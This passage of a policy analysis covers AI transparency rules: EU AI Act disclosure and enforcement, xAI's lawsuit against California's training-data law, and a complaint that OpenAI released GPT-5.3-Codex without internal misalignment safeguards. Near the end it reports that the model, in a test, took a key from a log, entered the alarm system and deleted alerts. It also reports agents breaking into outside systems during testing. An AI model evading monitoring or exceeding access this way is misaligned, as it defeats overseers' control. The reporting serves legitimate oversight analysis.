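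The framework must set out the developer's tiers of risk, its reasons for treating a risk as acceptable, and the safeguards it would need at each tier. It must also estimate when the developer will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached so far. The developer gives the AI Office unredacted access within five business days of confirming the framework or any update, and each update includes a changelog explaining what changed and why. At least once a year after releasing a model, the developer must also assess its own adherence, including "any instances of, and reasons for, non-adherence". SB 53 does not require companies to write such an assessment, though an outsider would find a developer's own account of where it violated its framework more useful than almost anything SB 53 makes public.

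The model report covers a particular model. Before release, the developer fully assesses the systemic risks and reports its measures to the AI Office. The report must also describe how the developer uses the model internally, including to develop or evaluate other models. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* points out that neither the code nor SB 53 specifies what a developer must say about this use.

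Under Measure 10.2 of the chapter, a signatory publishes summarised versions of its framework and model reports only if, and only as far as, this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. Even then, it may remove material to protect its safeguards or sensitive commercial information. It need not publish a summary for a model that qualifies as similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed.

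This leaves the developer wide discretion. SB 53 requires a company to publish except where a redaction is necessary, whereas the code requires publication only where publication is necessary. A developer could argue that it hardly ever is, because the AI Office already has the full text and can assess the risk itself. The researcher could answer that outsiders regularly find flaws that developers and officials miss, so the AI Office needs their help to assess the risk properly. Both readings are reasonable, but the developer makes the first decision, and the researcher has no procedure for getting the AI Office to overrule it.

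The condition matters less for the largest American developers than for companies below SB 53's revenue threshold, because the California law makes the largest developers publish anyway. A campaigner in Berlin can read OpenAI's framework on its website partly because of that law.

Most of the leading Western developers have signed the code of practice. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must prove in some other way that it meets its transparency and copyright duties. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Meta has not signed, and the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot are also missing from the Commission's list. A company that refuses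 to sign is still bound by the Act and must show "alternative adequate means" of compliance for the Commission to assess. However, it has made none of the code's specific promises, such as the five-day deadline or the yearly list of lapses.

### What the AI Office must keep confidential

Article 78 governs the information the AI Office obtains under these rules. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 78*, officials must protect trade secrets and source code, the conduct of investigations, and public and national security. An exception applies where EU trade-secrets law permits disclosure, for example to expose wrongdoing in the public interest.

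Some of the article's less prominent provisions could also affect outsiders. Authorities may request only strictly necessary data and must delete them once they are no longer needed, so the regulator may already have deleted its copy of a bad test result when someone asks about it. The Commission may also share confidential information with regulators outside Europe that have signed suitable agreements, so a foreign official could read a model report that is unavailable to European citizens.

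Margoni and King (2026), in *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act*, describe the Act's design as a set of tiers in which "sensitive information flows to narrower audiences under confidentiality". This design works only if someone in the narrower audience questions companies' secrecy claims, which Oxford Law Blogs (2025) listed among the challenges for enforcement.

The Commission has since adopted procedural rules for challenging companies' secrecy claims, which are an advance on SB 53. The rules, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), took effect in August 2026 and apply once the Commission opens a formal case that could end in a fine. It can then make a company justify each secrecy claim document by document and supply a redacted version with a short description of every deletion. If the company fails to do so, the Commission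 may assume that the documents contain no secrets. It can also release information over the company's objection if the information is not secret or if an overriding interest favours disclosure.

However, these rules mainly protect the accused developer. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) gives only the developer access to the case file, and lets it see the unredacted papers only through outside lawyers and experts. A campaign group whose evidence started the case would have no right to see the file.

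The group can still use a 2001 regulation on access to documents, which lets any EU citizen or resident ask the Commission for documents it holds, including those that companies have sent it. Article 78 doesn't repeal that right. But the Commission must refuse if disclosure would undermine a company's commercial interests or the purpose of an investigation, unless an overriding public interest justifies disclosure. The EU courts have also let the Commission presume that whole categories of competition files are confidential, and the AI Office could well claim the same presumption for its own files.

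A request for a full model report would therefore probably fail. A request for the dates on which a company filed its frameworks, or for a changelog with the sensitive lines removed, has a better chance, because the Commission must release any parts of a document that the exceptions don't cover. Even a refusal has some value, because the Commission must give reasons, and the applicant can challenge them before the European Ombudsman or the EU courts.

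### Who can complain, and about what

A company that builds on somebody else's model has the strongest position. The Act gives these "downstream providers" a right to complain that a model's developer has broken the rules, and the AI Office has set up an email address for these complaints. A complaint must explain why the sender qualifies, give reasons, and contain enough information for the Commission to assess the alleged breach, according to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). If a complaint leads the Commission to open a formal case, the Commission must hear the complainant before dropping the case. SB 53 gives outsiders no comparable rights.

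However, these companies have good reasons to keep quiet. As PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* notes, a firm that complains does so by name against a supplier it depends on. The developer can also read the file when it defends itself. The firm's interests are also narrower than the public's. It will care much more about whether the developer has told it enough to build a working product than about whether the developer tested properly for a risk to other people.

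Any person or organisation can use the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* to complain about AI systems that the AI Office supervises directly, but the Commission tells people not to use it for infringements of Articles 53 to 55, which set out the duties of model developers. The Act distinguishes a model from a system, which is the finished product built on it. Someone could therefore report that a developer's chatbot failed to tell people they were talking to a machine, but not that the developer had skipped a safety test or never published its training summary.

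A campaign group might get around this by putting its own small product on the market, built on the model it was worried about, and arguing that it had become a downstream provider. The AI Office might not accept this, since the group would have to explain why it qualifies. Otherwise, outsiders can write to the AI Office, with no right to an answer, or try to persuade a national authority to request an investigation, as the Act allows it to do. A Commission official told Soares that the Office would monitor concerns raised by EU citizens, but this assurance gives citizens no procedure to use. People who work for or with a developer can use a separate, anonymous whistleblower tool.

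The Act also provides for a scientific panel, whose tasks include alerting the AI Office to systemic risks. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* names the panel's 60 independent experts and lists their declarations of interest. The researcher with doubts about the power-grid test could write to one of them, and an expert who shared her doubts could raise them with colleagues who have the standing to alert the Office. This may be her most promising route, but the experts have signed confidentiality declarations, so she might never learn what happened to her letter. The pool of specialists is also as small here as in California. Three of the panel's members, Yoshua Bengio, Matthias Samwald and Markus Anderljung, helped to lead the drafting of the code's safety chapter.

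### What a published training summary reveals

The training summary is the only document the Act makes developers publish that outsiders can compare with the Act's demands. According to Recital 107, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, the summary should help people with legitimate interests, including copyright holders, to enforce their rights (text at Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 107*). It should also take account of trade secrets, and so be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed".

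The template therefore protects trade secrets by not asking for the most sensitive details, so developers have no need to redact their summaries. Open Future, a group that had proposed its own blueprint for the template, complained in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* that the AI Office had replaced precise figures for the size and make-up of datasets with broad ranges.

The template requires developers to list the public datasets they used and disclose their private ones, according to PYMNTS, a business news site. For material scraped from the web, they must list the top 10% of domain names by amount of data taken, so a newspaper could check whether its own domain is listed.

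The AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, searched for these summaries as enforcement began. It reported in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that it had found 39 and graded 38, mostly at C for transparency and between C-minus and D for usefulness. The Lab found that Anthropic publishes a separate summary for each model, which lets readers see differences that Google's single document for a whole family of models hides. But it had trouble finding Anthropic's page, criticised vague wording such as a statement that "some data" was collected up to a certain date, and found no information about which domains the company had scraped.

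Anthropic's summary gives none of the domain names that the template calls for. A rights holder could object to that omission straight away, using only the template and the summary. Reddit, for example, sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments to train Claude, and the summary neither supports nor contradicts the allegation. The AI Office can also act on such an objection, because it has the power to check whether a company has filled in the template correctly, as the Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* explains.

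The same article shows that the rights holder would gain little from a correction. The AI Office will neither check whether a developer used a particular work nor settle copyright disputes. A rights holder who wants compensation must still prove in a national court that the developer copied her work. A complete list of domains would help Reddit, which is large enough to appear on it, but a small publisher outside the top tenth of domains would learn nothing from being left off.

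Most developers state that they used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but do not say which version, so outsiders cannot check the claim. The archive's versions are dated and anyone can download them. If a researcher studying what models learn knew the version, she could inspect its pages for private information or for the answers to a test that the developer later used to promote the model.

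Neither reader can tell whether a summary omits a source entirely. Shen and colleagues identified this enforcement problem in data-disclosure laws. A well-completed template would only make such an omission harder to suspect.

The Lab thought that 20 models had no summary at all, though one was required. MiniMax was the only Chinese developer for which it found one. OpenAI had published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Lab conceded that this might be lawful if Sol is a modified version of Luna and not different enough to count as a new model. Outsiders can't settle the question because they don't know how OpenAI made Sol.

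Still, compliance had improved. Earlier in 2026, Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had published no summaries in the required form. By early August, all three had published them. The duty had applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not fine companies for ignoring it until August 2026. The timing suggests that the companies responded more to the prospect of enforcement than to the duty itself.

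### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test a model, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, that is €300 million, far more than the maximum fine under SB 53. The Office prefers to start with informal talks, which the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls "technical compliance dialogues", and to use its formal powers when those fall short.

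The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions for developers of systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the Commission had asked how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators and what they do with the evaluators' advice. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright, and contacted developers that had not published a training summary. Virkkunen did not name the companies.

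Over the summer, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations' systems during testing. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, reported that in September Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier reminded developers that the Commission could recall a model "in extreme cases". The Commission would not comment on which versions of the models were available in the EU, according to the same article. In October, Euronews reported that both companies had volunteered documents about the incidents, but that the AI Office had judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, relayed the report but noted that her outlet had not verified it.

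Constantin notes that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers such incidents, because it exempts research. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market, but Article 55 requires developers to address systemic risks that may stem from "the development" of a model. If the exemption applies, the AI Office has no power over some of the riskiest things developers do, and companies could decline to answer questions about them.

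The only enforcement steps reported so far are requests for information, which is unsurprising after four months. Outsiders know of these requests only from interviews, speeches and press reports, and have not seen the answers.

Amendments to the Act have changed little of this. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reported that the Digital Omnibus, a package the EU adopted in July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and later, and banned systems that generate non-consensual sexual imagery. The Commission's consolidated text marks the passages that the package altered, and none of them are in Article 53. PPC Land reports that the package rewrote Article 75, giving the AI Office exclusive supervision of AI systems inside the largest online platforms and adding daily penalties. The public complaint form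 covers those systems, so citizens can now complain about them directly to Brussels, though still not about how a developer tested a model.

### Informing a regulator or informing the public

There is a good case for the European approach. A company will tell a regulator bound to secrecy things it would never publish, such as a list of its own lapses or the details of a successful attack. The regulator can also check what the company says. Under the July rules, the Commission can demand a model's internal weights and source code, along with every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logging so that the developer cannot watch the evaluation. Readers of a system card can do none of this. The arrangement fits quite well with O'Neill's preference for informed and independent judgement over mass publication.

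The case depends on a regulator that is able and willing to act. The AI Office told Soares in July that it had 145 staff, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a campaign group, said about 35 worked on enforcement and argued that they should concentrate on the few companies building the most capable models. The Office also works under political pressure. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price". Under such pressure, an official might reasonably prefer another round of dialogue to a formal case, and outsiders could not tell whether that choice reflected patient supervision or reluctance to act.

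Publication lets outsiders check the regulator as well as the company, and the training summaries are a small example. A university group with no special access counted the missing summaries, named the companies and took its findings to the AI Office and the press. Less than three weeks later, the Office sent its first requests, including to developers that had published no summary. The Office may well have planned these already, so the timing doesn't prove that the group influenced it. But the group could find the gaps only because the law requires the summaries to be public. By contrast, if a developer sent the AI Office a thin and evasive model report and the Office accepted it, outsiders would not know there was a problem.

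## xAI's lawsuit over disclosing training data

California also makes developers publicly describe their training data, under a law that is older than SB 53 and covers many more companies. In December 2025 xAI, the Elon Musk company that makes the Grok chatbot, sued to stop the state from enforcing it. The company, since renamed SpaceXAI, argues that the US Constitution protects its right to keep this information to itself. If it wins on broad grounds, courts could also strike down other disclosure laws, including SB 53.

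### What AB 2013 requires

Assembly Bill 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems, meaning those that produce text, images or other content, to post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets on their websites. It applies to anyone who offers Californians such a system, free or paid. It has no size threshold and covers systems released since the start of 2022.

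The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024), lists twelve topics that a developer must cover, and the list is not exhaustive. The developer must name the sources or owners of the datasets, explain how the data serve the system's purpose, and give the number and types of data points. It must say whether the data include copyrighted material or personal information, whether it bought or licensed the data, and how and why it cleaned them. It must also say when it collected and first used the data, and whether it used synthetic data. Systems used only for security, for flying aircraft or for national defence are exempt.

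The act does not explain how detailed a "high-level summary" must be. "Sources" could mean a list of ten thousand websites or the phrase "the public internet". The law firm ECJ notes that legislators chose these words to replace a stricter duty to describe each dataset, because a developer's selection of datasets might itself be proprietary. But the firm says a single collective summary would arguably defeat the act's purpose, since readers couldn't tell which owner supplied which dataset.

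The act sets no penalties either. In *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, Sokhansanj (2026) expects the attorney general to enforce it through the Unfair Competition Law, California's general statute against unlawful business practices. Private people can sue under that statute only if they have lost money or property, so a reader cannot sue just because they find a summary has too little detail.

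AB 2013 has no exemption for trade secrets. SB 53 lets a company redact a secret and say that it has done so, but under AB 2013 a company that wants to protect a secret must either write vaguely or go to court. xAI did both, suing on 29 December and posting a short summary the next day.

### Trade secrets as property

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government from taking private property for public use without paying for it. xAI applied this rule to training data in its *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026), filed in a related Supreme Court case about drug prices. It points out that models differ partly because companies train them on different data. A company that has found a good combination wants to keep it from rivals, and xAI makes its staff sign confidentiality agreements and limits who can access the datasets, according to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block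 Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*.

A trade secret is information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner works to keep secret. US law treats trade secrets as property. Publishing one leaves its owner with nothing, whereas a landowner whose field the state builds a path across still has most of the field. xAI therefore argues that forced publication is in itself a taking, whatever the state's reasons, and California offers no compensation.

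The main precedent is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide makers' data. The Supreme Court held that the government takes property if it discloses trade secrets after explicitly promising to keep them confidential, because the owner relied on that promise when investing. xAI also cites *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), in which a federal appeals court let tobacco companies keep their ingredients secret even though the state wanted them published for health reasons.

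California replies that it wants only high-level descriptions and that xAI has not identified any secret it would have to publish. The state also told the trial court that xAI "should have expected that it would face increased regulatory scrutiny". The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, had accepted similar reasoning in 2025 in *PhRMA v. Stolfi*, a challenge to an Oregon law that makes drug companies explain their price rises. It held that firms in a highly regulated industry could not reasonably expect their secrets to stay confidential. xAI answers that pesticide makers were also highly regulated, and *Monsanto* still protected them.

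One weakness in xAI's claim is that AB 2013 contains no promise of confidentiality like the one in *Monsanto*. But generative AI was hardly a regulated industry when xAI started in 2023, which helps the company, and Sokhansanj thinks the act's retroactive reach could also strengthen its claim. The claim is weaker for data xAI gathered after September 2024, when Governor Newsom signed the bill.

### The right not to speak

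xAI's other main argument rests on the First Amendment. In *Wooley v. Maynard* (1977) the Supreme Court held that freedom of speech includes a right to stay silent, and later cases extended the right to companies and to plain statements of fact. A law that dictates what somebody must say normally has to pass strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test.

In *Zauderer* (1985), the Court made an exception for a rule about lawyers who advertised that clients would pay a fee only if they won. Their advertisements had to state whether losing clients would still owe court costs. xAI reads the exception as covering only rules that correct misleading advertising. It is not advertising its training data, so in its view there is nothing to correct and strict scrutiny applies.

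Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, explain the three tests a court might use.

| Test | What the law must satisfy | Who favours it here |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it; laws rarely pass | xAI |
| Intermediate scrutiny (*Central Hudson*) | Directly advances a substantial interest and demands no more than necessary | The trial judge |
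| *Zauderer* | Requires only factual, uncontroversial statements, reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome | California's supporters |

xAI is at its most persuasive on where the state's power would end. In *Stolfi* the Ninth Circuit treated facts about a product as commercial speech, which gets less protection, because they help buyers make informed decisions. By that standard, xAI says, a state could make Hermès explain how it chooses who may buy a Birkin bag. And if informing consumers is itself the state's goal, forcing a company to disclose will always advance it. xAI quotes a 2014 opinion by Brett Kavanaugh, then an appeals judge and now on the Supreme Court, who warned that there would be "no end to the information" states could demand.

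California calls the summaries factual product disclosures that help people compare systems and judge where their biases or limitations might come from. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit that filed a supporting brief with 28 scholars and civil society groups, compares them to the ingredients on a food label. Courts have not excused food makers from disclosing saturated fat just because they would rather not mention it. The brief adds that xAI writes its summary in its own words and can include any context it likes, and that xAI's own lawyers compared training data to ingredients when they argued about trade secrets. The comparison is good, but a food label doesn't reveal the recipe, and xAI fears that a detailed list of training data would reveal much of how its model is made.

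### The ruling and the appeal

xAI asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have blocked enforcement against it while the case went on. To get one, it had to show that it would probably win. Judge Jesus Bernal refused on 4 March 2026. PPC Land (2026) reports that he let the suit proceed, because California would not rule out enforcing the act against xAI, but found each of the company's claims too weak at this stage.

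The judge accepted that datasets could in principle be trade secrets, but found that xAI's trade-secret argument consisted mostly of abstractions and hypotheticals. xAI had conceded that many AI companies' datasets overlap. It said the differences mattered commercially, but never alleged that its own datasets were unique or unusually large, or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way. xAI also argued that the act was too vague because it didn't define "dataset". The judge observed that xAI used the word throughout its complaint without apparent trouble.

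The speech claim came closer to succeeding. Bernal decided that the summaries were probably commercial speech, because they help people choose between AI models. He thought the required statements might well be factual and uncontroversial, but he hesitated to extend *Zauderer* so far beyond advertising and applied intermediate scrutiny instead. He could not yet tell whether the act required more disclosure than necessary, and said xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning on this point later.

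He also rejected xAI's claim that the act's real aim was to root out bias and that it therefore discriminated by viewpoint. The language about bias came from a labour federation that supported the bill, and the act itself does not mention bias. California has since told the appeals court that the summaries help people assess bias, which may slightly strengthen xAI's argument.

The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November, and Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). The court had not published a decision by 28 November. The act remains in force during the appeal, and the trial court has paused its proceedings. Even a win for xAI might only block enforcement temporarily.

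The Supreme Court may change the law first. In June 2026 it asked the federal government for its view of the Oregon drug-price case, now called *PhRMA v. O'Day*. Morgan (2026) writes in *Justices' "CVSG" Signals Interest in Drug Companies' Challenge* that the Court goes on to hear roughly 70 to 75% of the cases in which it makes such a request. If the Court reverses the Ninth Circuit, California will lose the precedent that Bernal relied on most.

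The Ninth Circuit has blocked several disclosure laws. One made social media companies report how they moderate hate speech and misinformation, and another made online services assess the risks their products posed to children. In November 2026, the court let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked the parts on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts and avoid requiring judgements, especially judgements on the government's terms.

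AB 2013 mostly follows that advice, but SB 53 may be more open to challenge because it makes developers assess catastrophic risk as the state defines it, and such assessments are largely judgement. The disclosures outsiders most need in a safety dispute may therefore be the hardest for a state to defend. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling on speech could endanger SB 53 and its counterparts in New York and Illinois. A ruling on trade secrets alone would probably damage them less, and SB 53 already allows redactions. A spokesman for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which supports AB 2013, told Transformer that xAI's chance of winning was "probably pretty low".

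### What the companies posted

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all its systems in a few paragraphs. OpenAI says it uses publicly available data, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, amounting to trillions of tokens (the fragments of text or other content that a model processes). Some of the data "may be protected by copyright" and some may include personal information. OpenAI began collecting the data in about 2018 and is still doing so. The summary names no dataset, website or partner and does not distinguish between models, although OpenAI's EU summary for GPT-6 Astra covers that model specifically.

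xAI's posting also names only broad groups, including public internet data and third-party material, according to Popular AI. xAI itself describes it as a high-level disclosure that reveals no trade secrets. A more orderly format doesn't necessarily help. Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) goes through the statutory topics under numbered headings, but under "purpose" it says that the data further a mission to unite emotional and raw intelligence.

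An illustrator who suspects that one of these companies trained on her drawings would learn almost nothing from these disclosures. OpenAI admits that it may use copyrighted data, but that includes nearly everything published online, and a collection period from 2018 to the present rules out little of her recent work. A researcher worried about bias would want to know which languages, countries or publications dominate the data, and couldn't learn that from these broad categories.

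Safety researchers want to know, more specifically, whether developers remove dangerous material from their training data. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a campaign group, argues in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) that removing certain data is probably the best way to stop a model from helping someone build a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. Outsiders can't tell whether a developer has done this. OpenAI says only that it processes its data to improve "performance and accuracy". Since AB 2013 requires developers to say why they cleaned their data, a reader could fairly ask whether OpenAI filtered out dangerous material and, if so, why its summary doesn't mention the filtering. A short answer would be useful and fairly safe to publish, though a full list of the removed documents would show attackers what to read.

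A reader's best objection is that the summaries do not comply with the act, because "publicly available data" describes a type of source without identifying any particular one. But the attorney general would have to agree, and the large companies' summaries may already have set the standard in practice. The law firm Goodwin (2026) reported that many developers had been waiting to see what OpenAI and Anthropic posted and would probably base their own summaries on it.

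California also has a reason not to demand more detail while the lawsuit lasts. Sokhansanj points out that if summaries as general as OpenAI's are enough, xAI will struggle to show that complying would reveal any of its secrets. The state's easiest defense is therefore that the act requires very little. If California wins with that argument, a developer could quote it against any later demand for detail.

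### Who decides what is a secret

The best argument for keeping training data secret is that a detailed summary is more useful to rivals than to anyone else. Suppose xAI found, after a year of failed experiments, that an obscure archive of engineering manuals made Grok much better at mathematics. A rival that saw the archive in xAI's summary could license it the next week and skip the experiments. Most users would gain little from knowing about the archive, since they can judge Grok by trying it. Even if xAI later won its case, the rival would still know about the archive. Companies that expect rivals to copy such discoveries have less reason to pay for the experiments that lead to them.

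xAI told the appeals court that even a partial account of its sources could tip off competitors in this way. The fact that OpenAI and Anthropic complied without apparent difficulty is only a partial answer, because OpenAI's summary is too general to show what a detailed one would cost. The Center for AI and Digital Policy objects that xAI is claiming other people's personal data and copyrighted works as its own secrets. That is a reasonable complaint about fairness, but a selection can be valuable even when somebody else owns every item in it.

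Outsiders still can't judge whether a particular claim of secrecy is true. Trade secret law protects only what the owner keeps hidden, so a company strengthens its claim by hiding more. Suppose the illustrator asks which image archives xAI used, and xAI replies that the list is a trade secret. She could rebut this by showing that rivals already know the list or would gain nothing from it, but she would need the list to show either. Stephany Kim of the Knight Institute, which filed a brief supporting California, says that AI companies shouldn't be "the ones deciding what the public gets to know about them".

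A judge can test a company's claim of secrecy by making it specify the secret and, if necessary, reading it in private. Bernal insisted on specifics, and xAI's claim failed for lack of them, but he had no occasion to order a fuller summary. AB 2013 gives nobody outside a courtroom the job of testing such claims. The company decides how vague its summary is and doesn't have to disclose that anything is missing.

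Under Oregon's drug-price law, companies report to a state agency, which publishes what it receives but withholds trade secrets unless it decides that the public interest requires their release. Under a similar law for AI, the illustrator could try to persuade an official who had seen the list to publish it. But the drug companies have asked the Supreme Court to review provisions of Oregon's law, including the power to publish trade secrets in the public interest.

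## The complaint against OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI's training-data summary is too general for anyone to prove it wrong, but its safety documents are much more specific. In February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project used those documents to accuse OpenAI of breaking the law. The watchdog group, which tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and breaches of them, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a new model that writes software, without safeguards that the company's own framework required. Anyone could have made the same argument, because the main evidence was on OpenAI's website.

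### From the framework to the system card

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two danger ratings, High and Critical, for each of three kinds of ability, including cybersecurity. A model is High in cybersecurity if it removes the bottlenecks that stop attackers from working on a larger scale, for example by running whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. The framework requires OpenAI to protect such a model from theft, stop customers from misusing it, and help improve cyberdefence. It also requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment", meaning heavy use by OpenAI's own staff and systems.

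A misaligned model pursues aims its developer didn't intend, perhaps by deceiving staff or sabotaging their research. If it is also very good at hacking, it might be able to switch off the software meant to catch it.

OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity as a precaution, according to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). It had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level, but the model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's hacking tests. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that it was the company's first model to reach High, Fortune (2026) reported on the day of the release.

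The card's introduction says that the rating meant "activating the associated safeguards". Most of the safeguards the card describes are against misuse by customers. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a help page for users, also says the rating requires additional safeguards. It describes training the model to refuse malicious requests and sending suspicious ones to a weaker model. Neither measure would do much about a model misbehaving inside OpenAI.

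The card covers that danger in a short passage near the end. OpenAI had been monitoring its staff's use of such models for five months, but the software reviewed a model's actions only afterwards. OpenAI conceded that this did not prevent harm in a way "that would be adequate for a Safeguards Report", the document in which it justifies its safeguards under the framework. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the Midas Project's own account of the case, Gallagher contrasts this admission with the claim in the introduction.

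The argument needs five steps, and OpenAI openly disputed only the first.

| Step | Public document | OpenAI's position |
|---|---|---|
| A High rating in cybersecurity requires misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use | Preparedness Framework | Only if the model also has long-range autonomy |
| GPT-5.3-Codex has that rating | System card | Agreed, as a precaution |
| OpenAI used the model internally on a large scale | System card, in part | No reported dispute |
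| The safeguards fell short of the High standard | System card, by inference | Not required for this model |
| A large developer must comply with its framework | SB 53 | Says it complied |

In the card, OpenAI confirms that it used the model internally but doesn't say how much. The monitoring covered all internal use of Codex through standard tools, which suggests heavy use but doesn't prove it. The last step also depends on the Preparedness Framework being the one OpenAI had to follow under SB 53. OpenAI did not deny this in its reported replies.

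The fourth step is the hardest for an outsider to establish. The card shows that one safeguard was inadequate, but other evidence, such as tests of the model's values or strict limits on what the model can access, could also count under the framework. OpenAI might have had enough of this evidence to meet the standard. If it did, it could have ended the argument by saying so, but it said instead that the standard didn't apply.

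### OpenAI's reply

Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, quotes a spokesperson as saying OpenAI was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". The company had already explained its reasoning in the system card, before anyone complained. It wrote that it had "recently realized" that the framework's ambiguous wording could suggest that every model rated High in cybersecurity needed safeguards for internal use. It said it had meant to require them only when high cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, which the framework defines as the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a full cyberattack, without human direction. The spokesperson said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in proxy tests, and that internal experts, including the company's Safety Advisory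 Group, had confirmed this.

The framework gives this reading some support. The phrase "in conjunction with" appears in the entry for High cybersecurity, in the column describing the risk, where OpenAI explains that a model with long-range autonomy that could get past monitoring might stop the company from controlling any other risk. OpenAI also tells staff in the framework to choose safeguards by first working out how a risk could come about. It is reasonable to think that a model that can't cause a particular kind of harm needs no safeguards against it.

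But the column that lists the safeguards doesn't mention autonomy. The drafters could easily have added it as a condition, since the column already says that the misuse safeguards apply to external deployment and the misalignment safeguards to large-scale internal deployment. An appendix is an even bigger problem for OpenAI. It lists five arguments the company can use to show that it has met the misalignment standard, and one is that the model can't act autonomously. A lack of autonomy is therefore a way to meet the standard, not a reason the standard doesn't apply, as OpenAI treated it.

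The distinction changes what OpenAI has to prove. Under the appendix, the company must have evaluations showing that the model cannot act alone in the way the company fears. Under its own reading, OpenAI could go ahead because it did "not yet have evidence" that the model could. In the system card, OpenAI admits that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and no settled threshold for it, and that it relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a test of work on a computer's command line. Although OpenAI assumed the model was a dangerous hacker because it couldn't rule that out, it took the lack of confirmation of autonomy as grounds to assume the model was not autonomous.

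Other results in the card are mixed. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model kept making progress on difficult tasks over tens of hours. OpenAI thought the model's performance on simulated networks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". In one exercise, the model set off so many alarms that the system stopped it from finishing. It then found a key in a log, got into the alarm system and deleted the alerts. But it solved none of the problems in the security company Irregular's test of multi-stage attacks. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found little covert misbehaviour. It also found the model so good at sabotage in simple simulated settings that this "may reduce confidence in safety arguments that rely primarily on inability", which is the kind of argument OpenAI made in its reply.

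According to Nolan, the Midas Project made a similar point, that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. The complaint fits the framework's text better than OpenAI's reply does, although none of this proves that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy as the framework defines it. OpenAI owed at least a documented case that the model was safe to use internally, and it could have argued there that the model lacked such autonomy if it had had the tests to support this.

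Several critics were blunter about the wording. Nathan Calvin, general counsel at the advocacy group Encode, wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me", and Gallagher cites the AI writers Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler for the same conclusion. Calvin isn't neutral, since an analysis for the California State Assembly lists Encode among the sponsors of SB 53. OpenAI isn't neutral either, but outsiders can at least read the table and the appendix and judge for themselves.

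### Who settles an ambiguity

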